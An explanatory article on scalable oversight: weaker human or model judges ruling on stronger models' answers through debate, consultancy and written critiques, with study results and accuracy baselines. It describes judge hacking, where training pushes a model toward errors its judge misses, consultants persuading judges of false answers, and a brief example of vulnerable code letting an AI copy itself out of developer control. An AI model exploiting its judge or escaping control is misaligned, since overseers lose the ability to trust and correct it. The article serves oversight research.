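# Weaker judges ruling on stronger AI models' arguments

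## Why a weaker judge would decide on a stronger model's work

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. In one family of approaches, a capable model produces an answer, other models may criticize it or argue about it, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides whether the answer is right. Developers can use a single ruling to accept or reject a piece of work, or many thousands of rulings as the reward for training the stronger model.

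For example, an office manager who writes a little code might ask a model for a program to plan the bookings for a meeting room. Given a list of requests, each with a start and an end, the program should accept as many as it can without overlaps. The manager knows no method for this and could not have written the forty lines the model returns. The program runs, and its output looks sensible on a few made-up requests, but the manager still has to decide whether it is correct.

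Software companies already face a milder version of this on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one firm from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the firm labeled about 90% of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) as AI-authored. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, so these measures showed no damage from the thinner review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of the developers asked at a larger company had shifted their reviewing toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Unlike the office manager, whom more time would not help much, many of these reviewers could presumably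 have written the code themselves, given the time.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces several outputs, each output gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The source of these scores matters here.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. The reward model scores the outputs during training because paying people to read them all would cost too much. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

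Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human judges with a language model. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early case, trained a model to be harmless using preference labels from an AI, with no human labels for harmlessness. The AI judge can also give the reward directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge model votes eight times on whether a solution is correct, and the reward is the share of favorable votes, so six favorable votes earn 0.75.

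The remaining source is an ordinary program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a script compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against test cases. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used test cases from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Such a check costs almost nothing and returns the same score every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable by a program whenever possible.

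Often it isn't. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check tracks the real quality closely
- solutions to the same problem can be ranked

LeetCode exercises come close because somebody wrote the tests beforehand. An open-ended medical question lacks the first property. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a good reply has to be correct, complete, relevant, safe and well reasoned all at once. There is no final number to compare with an answer key. Developers can break quality down into a checklist, but someone or something has to rule on every item, and the total is still a proxy for what they wanted. Kenton and colleagues also name summaries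 of long documents, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values as cases. Developers can't realistically avoid using a judge for work like this, so they can only choose which judge to use.

### The hope and the worry

A weak judge may still be useful because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this in their research program, for many tasks though not all. They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare "yes" takes as much knowledge as answering. They think the advantage returns if the judge also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to come up with. This last claim matters a great deal, because a wrong answer can also come with a fluent explanation.

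Wei gives examples from across the range. A sudoku solution takes moments to check but much longer to find. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. The manager can see at a glance whether the booking program's plan contains overlapping bookings, but it is harder to tell whether a better plan exists.

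All of these comparisons assume that the errors are accidental. But a model trained on a judge's approval gets rewarded for whatever the judge approves, including wrong answers that look right. If the judge consistently misses a certain kind of error, training will tend to push the model toward making it, even without any intent to deceive. Winning approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right is called judge hacking. It makes checking harder, because the judge has to handle any output that training might produce, not just typical ones.

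### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second model argue against the first. They start by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. For harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognize when it goes well. For tasks harder still, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and a system that points out flaws would help. But an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, so someone has to be able to answer it, and that answer may need a rebuttal in turn.

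"AI Safety via Debate" proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two agents thought decisive, not the full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the paper treats as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

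They also give a mathematical analogy, in which the debaters play perfectly and the judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). *H* alone can answer the questions *q* in the class P. If one agent may offer a supporting statement *x* for *H* to check, the condition for "yes" becomes ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which gives the class NP. If an opponent may then answer with any *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). If the two alternate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

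Counting primes is an example. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks the wrong part, and eventually they reach a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

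The theorem assumes that the debaters are flawless and that the judge gets the last small step right. Human judges may get it wrong. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and they leave open whether human judges are good enough for the scheme to work at all.

### Who speaks, and what the judge reads

Researchers have since tried several arrangements with the same judge, in which models play different roles. A proposer produces the answer. A critic examines it and either reports flaws or agrees. A consultant argues alone for one answer, while two debaters argue against each other. One model can fill more than one role under different instructions. Kenton and colleagues, for example, train a single model both to write solutions and to criticize them.

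Suppose the manager's program sorts the requests by starting time and accepts each one that still fits. This is a mistake because, given requests for 9:00–17:00, 10:00–11:00 and 11:00–12:00, it accepts the first and refuses the other two, when it could have accepted those two instead. Sorting by finishing time fixes this. In every arrangement the judge has the task and the program, but the rest varies.

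| Arrangement | What else the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Unaided baseline | Nothing |
| Critique-assisted labeling | A critic's note with the three requests above: the program accepts one, but two are possible |
| Consultancy | A consultant's case for the program: it never refuses a request that fits when its turn comes, so it wastes no opportunity. The judge may be able to ask questions |
| Debate | The case for the program and the counterexample, with any replies from the two sides |

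A critique helps a judge most when it supplies something like this counterexample, which the manager would probably never have found but can confirm by hand in half a minute. The consultant's premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, and a judge who reads only the consultant's argument has to notice that without help.

Who picks the consultant's side also matters. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) has the consultant argue each question twice, once for the right answer and once for a wrong one. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose, which is closer to ordinary use, where a model explains its own work. Similarly, some experimenters require the critic to object, while *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026)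 lets it agree with the proposer, so the judge also learns something from the critic's choice to object.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

The manager and the model have the same forty lines but differ in skill, so the gap between them is one of capability. In an information gap, the stronger model has material that the judge cannot see.

Overseeing highly capable AI will mainly involve gaps in capability, but experimenters began with gaps in knowledge. In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people, so there was little superior reasoning to oversee. Irving and colleagues therefore used debaters who knew more than the judge, rather than debaters who reasoned better. In their one formal experiment, two players saw a handwritten digit and the judge, a small image classifier, did not. One player had to name the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single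 pixels. From six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the dishonest player commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

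No player could misreport a pixel, though. Tests built on an information gap generally have this problem, because they let the debaters give the judge facts it can trust. The usual version in language is a reading test. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show certified quotations from it to a judge who has not. Each quotation is new evidence that the judge can rely on. Across a capability gap, there may be nothing left to reveal. The judge already has the whole program or math problem, and the models can only offer reasoning, which the judge has to be able to follow. In their 2024 paper, Kenton and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work for limiting the judge artificially by hiding the text, and they add tasks in math, logic and science where both sides see everything. Success with hidden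 stories is only limited evidence of success on those tasks.

### Testing on questions with known answers

Nearly all of this research develops methods for questions that nobody can grade but tests them on questions with an answer key, because without a key no one could tell whether the judge was right. Kenton and colleagues use math problems. They train on the judge's verdicts alone and use the reference answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trains on the answers. They note that if such answers existed in real use, one would train on them directly and skip the judge.

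Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed a plan for such experiments, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then test whether the first group, with the model's help, can reproduce the second group's judgments. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a procedure. Non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied that it does the task reliably, without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. Experts then score the result. In the paper's running example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or medical texts, and clinicians grade the advice. The non-experts are in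 the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human expert, except that here experts can catch their mistakes. Most experiments simplify the procedure further by replacing the experts with a fixed answer key. Many also use a small model as the non-expert, which is cheaper and faster than hiring people.

One commenter on Cotra's essay doubted that the problem was new or likely to be solved. The commenter argued that business owners who know no law have always had to write contracts with lawyers who don't know what the owners want, and that an owner who is also a legal expert would usually still get a better contract. The comparison is fair, although an owner cannot retrain the lawyer or have a second copy of the lawyer challenge every clause at almost no cost.

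Relying on an answer key is also limiting, because questions that have one tend to be more clear-cut than the work that needs a judge. Elasky and colleagues, who use code, logic and math, write that they are unsure whether their results will transfer to fuzzier tasks. Sandwiching also stops being possible once no expert is more capable than the model. Cotra argues that if a technique has worked for judges at several levels of ability and in several fields, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail just as models pass the best humans. This is an extrapolation, and how far to trust it depends on whether the gains persist as the gap in ability between judge and model grows.

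## Measuring the judge before adding help

Suppose a judge reads a model's critiques and then rules correctly on 75% of answers. That figure doesn't show whether the critiques helped. To interpret it, an experimenter needs three other scores, and should collect them first:

1. the unaided baseline, with no argument or critique to read
2. the stronger model's own accuracy when someone simply asks it the question
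3. the score from pure deference, which a judge would get by accepting whatever the model says without checking it

The assisted score comes last, and it should beat all three. If it doesn't beat the unaided baseline, the help was at best useless. But that baseline can be very easy to beat. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that in a reading test with hidden text, the unaided judge has less information than a judge who hears arguments about the story. The model's own accuracy is harder to beat. If the model scores 80% alone and 75% once a judge rules on its answers, a developer who only wants right answers would do better without the judge.

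A judge who always defers to the model usually scores the same as the model alone, because the judge accepts all of its mistakes too. The two scores differ when an experimenter tells the model what to argue. In assigned consultancy, if the model is given the wrong side half the time, a judge who always defers scores 50%. Judges can score above 50% and still do worse than the model would have done answering on its own.

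### Beyond accuracy

Imagine that the office manager now has 100 booking programs to rule on, and 80 of them are correct. Every verdict falls into one of four groups: correct programs accepted (true positives, *TP*), correct programs rejected (false negatives, *FN*), faulty programs accepted (false positives, *FP*) and faulty programs rejected (true negatives, *TN*). The usual measures combine these counts:

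- accuracy = (*TP* + *TN*) / (*TP* + *TN* + *FP* + *FN*)
- false acceptance rate = *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*), the share of faulty programs that get through
- false rejection rate = *FN* / (*FN* + *TP*), the share of correct programs that the judge turns down
- macro-F1 = the average of 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*) and 2*TN* / (2*TN* + *FP* + *FN*)
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

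The first fraction in macro-F1 scores the judge's acceptances and the second scores the rejections. Because they count equally, a judge can't make up for ignoring the rarer group by doing well on the common one. The MCC is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. It runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when the two are uncorrelated.

| Judge | *TP* | *FN* | *FP* | *TN* | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
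|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Accepts 80 at random (average result) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Checks, with some skill | 68 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The manager who accepts everything is 80% accurate. The F1 score is 160/180, or about 0.89, for acceptances and 0 for rejections, so macro-F1, their average, is 0.44. (The MCC formula divides by zero here, and the result is set to 0 by convention.) The manager who checks has the same accuracy but catches 12 of the 20 faulty programs. Accepting programs at random gives a macro-F1 of 0.50, higher than accepting everything, though neither method distinguishes good programs from faulty ones. A macro-F1 therefore means little without the score that chance would give on the same mix of answers.

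It also helps to separate the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, do. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *q*₁ the judge's accuracy where the model is right, and *q*₀ the judge's accuracy where it is wrong. Then:

judge's accuracy = *a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀

Deference scores *a*, so the judge beats it only if (1 − *a*) × *q*₀ is greater than *a* × (1 − *q*₁). This means the judge must overturn more wrong answers than right ones. The manager who checks rejects 12 faulty programs and 12 correct ones, so checking only ties with deference.

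This gets harder as the model improves. With 80% of programs correct, a manager who catches 60% of the faulty ones can tolerate a false rejection rate of up to 15%. With 95% correct, the limit is about 3%, because there are far more correct programs for each faulty one.

A judge who is only as accurate as deferring to the model may still be worth having. If a faulty program would lose somebody's money, and a rejection only means asking for another program, the manager should prefer rejecting a good program to accepting a faulty one. In training, a judge who accepts everything gives every output the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. But a developer who reports only accuracy can't tell a useful judge from one who accepts everything when their accuracy is the same.

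### An encouraging result from 2022

Bowman and colleagues reported the first three kinds of accuracy (unaided, model alone and assisted) in their test of sandwiching. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was too short to read the story. Participants could chat freely with a language model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant, and could reset the conversation at any time.

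| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best-scored of 20 written-out chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People scored much higher with the model's help than either they or the model did alone. A weighted vote among the assisted participants did better still, with 78.0% and 86.0%. Participants said they asked the model for specific facts before asking for an answer, put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and learned to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. In the reading task, they asked for quotations, which they could look up in the story.

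The experiment was small, though, with five participants and 100 questions per condition for each task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group for scoring too well without help (84% and 89%), because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which no one could do in real oversight. On the exam questions, participants' confidence rose from 54% to 80%, faster than their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues warned that participants sometimes gave highly confident wrong answers, and they didn't think the method was good enough for overseeing more capable systems.

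### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person and a model can do better together than either does alone, even if the person never judges the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses on the others. The person scores 40% + 30% = 70%. The model scores 75%, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the known questions and copies the model on the rest, the total is 40% + (0.75 × 60%) = 85%.

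Together they score 10 points higher than the model alone and 15 higher than the person alone. But the person caught the model's errors only on questions whose answers the person already knew. If a later model also gets that 40% of questions right, it scores 85% by itself and the person adds nothing.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspected that something like this explained part of the 2022 result, and went back to the transcripts. On the exam questions, longer conversations ended in right answers less often, the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examining the model had been what helped. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. On the timed stories, where hardly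 anyone could have known the answer beforehand, the researchers found no such relationship.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. People presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, and might have done even worse on them with a shorter conversation. The reading results also need another explanation, and finding quotations in the text seems a likely one. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simple strategy may account for some of the gain on factual questions.

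### Two attempts to beat deference

They then ran two experiments using two-option questions whose answers few participants would know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, a constructed language. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the first experiment in detail in an earlier, longer version of the paper, posted under the same title.

In that experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one from each field. They first gave a guess and a probability, questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, for as long as they wanted, and then answered again. Half also read two model-written arguments before the conversation, one for each option. The experimenters chose each person's four questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right,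 and they couldn't use other sources.

Alone, the judges got 55% right, barely better than guessing. With the model's help, they got 71% right overall. Those who had only the conversation scored 69%, and those who also saw both arguments scored 73%. The model alone scored 75%, which was significantly higher than the 69% but not distinguishable from the 73%. The help therefore passed the first test easily but failed the other two. An experimenter who had measured only the unaided baseline would have reported a 16-point gain.

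Participants showed some discernment. They moved toward the model's answer about half as far, in log-odds, when it was wrong as when it was right. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments also did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone got the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together useful information. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer in that conversation. A model that contradicts itself less would give people fewer chances to catch its errors.

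The second experiment gave judges more time and let them check answers against outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised the probability. Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

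The model's answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants who didn't get the research questions scored 74% and those who did scored 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first wave of 67 people, the research questions lowered scores slightly but significantly (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

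More worryingly, people on average became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Several explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the model. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." A layperson who spends 20 minutes on evidence law will usually find support for some part of a plausible answer, but the exception that defeats it is much harder to find. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what a person already believes.

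Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answer, while two others got only 50% and 58%. Because the group was small and not randomly assigned, this can't show that seeing the model's answer lowered good researchers' scores, but it is a reason to include a larger unaided group in the next experiment.

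These null results cover only two simple kinds of help, tested with lay judges on two-choice questions. Neither experiment tried a debate with several rounds. The research questions GPT-4 suggested were also poor. For the twelve questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer. A current model would probably suggest better ones, but its wrong answers would probably be more convincing too. Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. They recommend comparing any new method with open consultancy, in which the model picks its own side, because judges who defer to the model already score well.

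### The questions the model gets wrong

Later experiments with newer models show why the split into *q*₀ and *q*₁ matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. By the simple rule, this help beats all three baselines. But people had mostly adopted the model's good suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

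Shi and colleagues found that help can even make people worse at catching errors. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. They took the most common answer among three people. In one form of help, people saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

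| | Claude Sonnet's three answers | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

The overall scores barely moved, while people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The conditions were compared without randomization, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. But deferring to the model would produce this pattern. In the example of the person who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, accuracy without help is 70% on the questions the model gets wrong, because half the guesses are right. With the model's help, it falls to 40% on those questions, even though overall accuracy rises from 70% to 85%.

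These baselines can be beaten. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a search-equipped AI rater check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% and individual people on 75.1%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the study used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people on the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. When people could also see the AI's search results and selected evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, the combined score rose to 91.3%. People relied too much on the AI when they were shown its explanation, verdict and confidence.

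Here people had something the AI lacked, and a rule sent them only the cases where that was likely to matter. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they report, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, though the rule beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help did harm. A baseline measured without help in the first week of a project may therefore be out of date a few weeks later.

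### Scoring the reward for honesty

The judge's accuracy also depends on which answer the stronger model chooses to argue for, and a model that is honest today may stop being honest if training rewards something else. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with OpenTrust, an arrangement in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on grade-school math problems, it argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score over 90% on judge accuracy, even though it involves no oversight.

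They propose measuring how much better a model does with the judge by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. For each question, the experimenter runs the arrangement twice. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of *p*(true). In the other it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability of *p*(false). The agent score difference is:

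ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is 0 and a model gains nothing by being honest. A negative score would mean that the judge is more likely to believe the lying model.

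The measure also works for a judge who hears no argument. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 gives the false one 0.3, for a score of about 0.85. A model rewarded for matching this judge's opinion should tell the truth, but only on questions where the judge already favors the true answer. In a debate where identical models speak at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript, so the score depends only on the probability the judge assigns to the true answer. Judge accuracy was therefore reasonable for measuring this kind of debate, but misleading for comparing it with consultancy.

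In a small trial on 100 of the math problems, the judge was GPT-4o-mini and the stronger models were DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Claude 3.5. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, but the judge did not. The unaided judge got 1.24 on a version of the score based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. Reading one argument left the score almost unchanged at 1.23, and debate raised it to between 1.37 and 1.42. When the judge could question a single consultant, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, apparently because the consultant could talk the judge into either answer.

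Debate does modestly better than no help at all, and the evidence comes from one judge model and easy problems. The method also assumes that a model told to argue for a wrong answer lies about as well as one that has learned to lie for reward. The score is an average, so an arrangement could favor honesty on almost every question and still reward a rare, disastrous lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a single piece of vulnerable code that lets an AI copy itself out of the developer's control, and they suggest also examining the worst scores in future tests.

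## Showing the judge a written critique

In critique-assisted labeling, the developer gets an answer from the proposer, has a critic describe any problems with it, shows the judge the answer and the critique, and records the judge's verdict. The method works to the extent that real flaws are hard for the judge to find but easy to confirm, like the one in the booking program.

The developer has to decide whether the critic may agree with the answer. A critic that must object to a flawless answer can only nitpick or invent flaws. In an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made the critic object every time, though the same model could separately estimate whether the answer had any flaw. Even without such a rule, the wording of the request can bias the critic. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026)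 reports that models overcorrect when asked whether code meets its requirements, and links this bias to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes. However, a critic that may agree will endorse a flawed answer if it misses the flaws.

A longer list of objections is more likely to include the real problem, but also more likely to include a false one. The developer can let the judge weigh the critique freely or require it to test every objection, for example by working through a counterexample by hand. Testing takes time, and a weak judge may get the test wrong.

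### What an invented flaw costs

Suppose the manager gets another 100 booking programs, 30 of which are wrong. Working alone, the manager rejects 15 of the wrong ones and 7 of the right ones.

| How the manager decides | Wrong programs rejected (of 30) | Right programs rejected (of 70) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 15 | 7 | 78% |
| Follows a careful critic | 24 | 7 | 87% |
| Follows a critic that often invents flaws | 24 | 21 | 73% |
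| Tests that critic's objections first | 20 | 7 | 83% |

Both critics flag nine wrong programs that the manager would have missed. Following such a critic helps only if it flags fewer than 16 correct programs. At 21, the manager would have done better without any critique. Accepting every program would have scored 70%, only three points less.

In the last row, the manager confirms 20 of the 24 real flaws and rejects 14 of the 21 invented ones. Accuracy rises to 83% even with the worse critic, so a judge who checks critiques more reliably can tolerate more invented flaws.

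People who maintain free software already have this problem. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid for reports of security flaws, after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Adding more critics doesn't necessarily help. In the paper's own experiments, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw, but a single practical test showed that it didn't.

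A developer can also have a model filter the critique before the judge sees it, but the filter removes real flaws along with false ones. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) tried this on an automated code reviewer. In the setting that found the most bugs, the filter lowered the false alarm rate from 88% to 75% but also lowered the share of key bugs found from 31% to 20%.

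### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. Paid labelers then wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, in some cases deliberately hiding a flaw.

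With help, labelers reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

A labeler who believes invented critiques would also report more flaws, so these figures alone don't show that the critiques helped. Better evidence is that labelers found the hidden flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' critiques, so the extra flaws were about as likely to be real as the others.

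Most of the extra flaws were minor, though, and people can judge these summaries fairly well on their own in about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues warn that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. They counted the flaws found and had no answer key for scoring the labelers' overall ratings.

### Flaws a model detects but doesn't report

A critique can only convey what the critic puts into words. To measure how much it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and then chose between them in two ways. They compared three quantities:

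- *G*, the average quality of a single answer
- *D*, the quality after keeping the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to be flawed
- *C*, the quality after keeping the answer whose critique a human finds less severe (an invalid critique counts as the least severe)

If *D* is greater than *C*, the model's rating contains information about quality that its critiques don't convey. On summaries, *D* − *C* was positive and didn't shrink as models got larger, even though their critiques improved. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize those answers improved even faster. On four artificial tasks with answers a program could check, the difference was positive for a logic puzzle and negative for addition and reading comprehension, so it apparently depends on the task.

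Some of the gap on summaries may arise because the model recognizes the writing style of a labeler who tends to make mistakes, without being able to identify the specific mistake. Even so, an empty or trivial critique is weak evidence that an answer is good, because the critic may rate the answer as probably flawed without explaining why.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI's next test used a harder and more practical task. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The training had three main steps:

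1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained invented or trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall.
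3. From the overall rankings, the researchers trained a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

The inserted bugs made the second step much easier because a contractor who already knows where the bug is can tell at once whether a critique found it. When the researchers left the inserted bugs out of the training data, the critics did much worse.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. Raters who didn't know which critiques came from a model preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made. The 63% figure is closer to ordinary use, although a person had already noticed every bug in that set.

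CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial points than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that they could trade one kind of error for the other through the length of the critique. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one that maximized

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized

A larger λ favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also make more false claims. The researchers didn't know which value was best for collecting training data, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each value. For the manager, the best value would depend on how many invented flaws the manager can recognize and how many programs are wrong.

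The researchers also gave human reviewers CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented and trivial problems than CriticGPT's, though more than those people wrote alone. Jain and colleagues summarize this as the team failing to outperform the AI alone. That seems a little harsh, since at the same level of thoroughness the teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did at any setting of λ.

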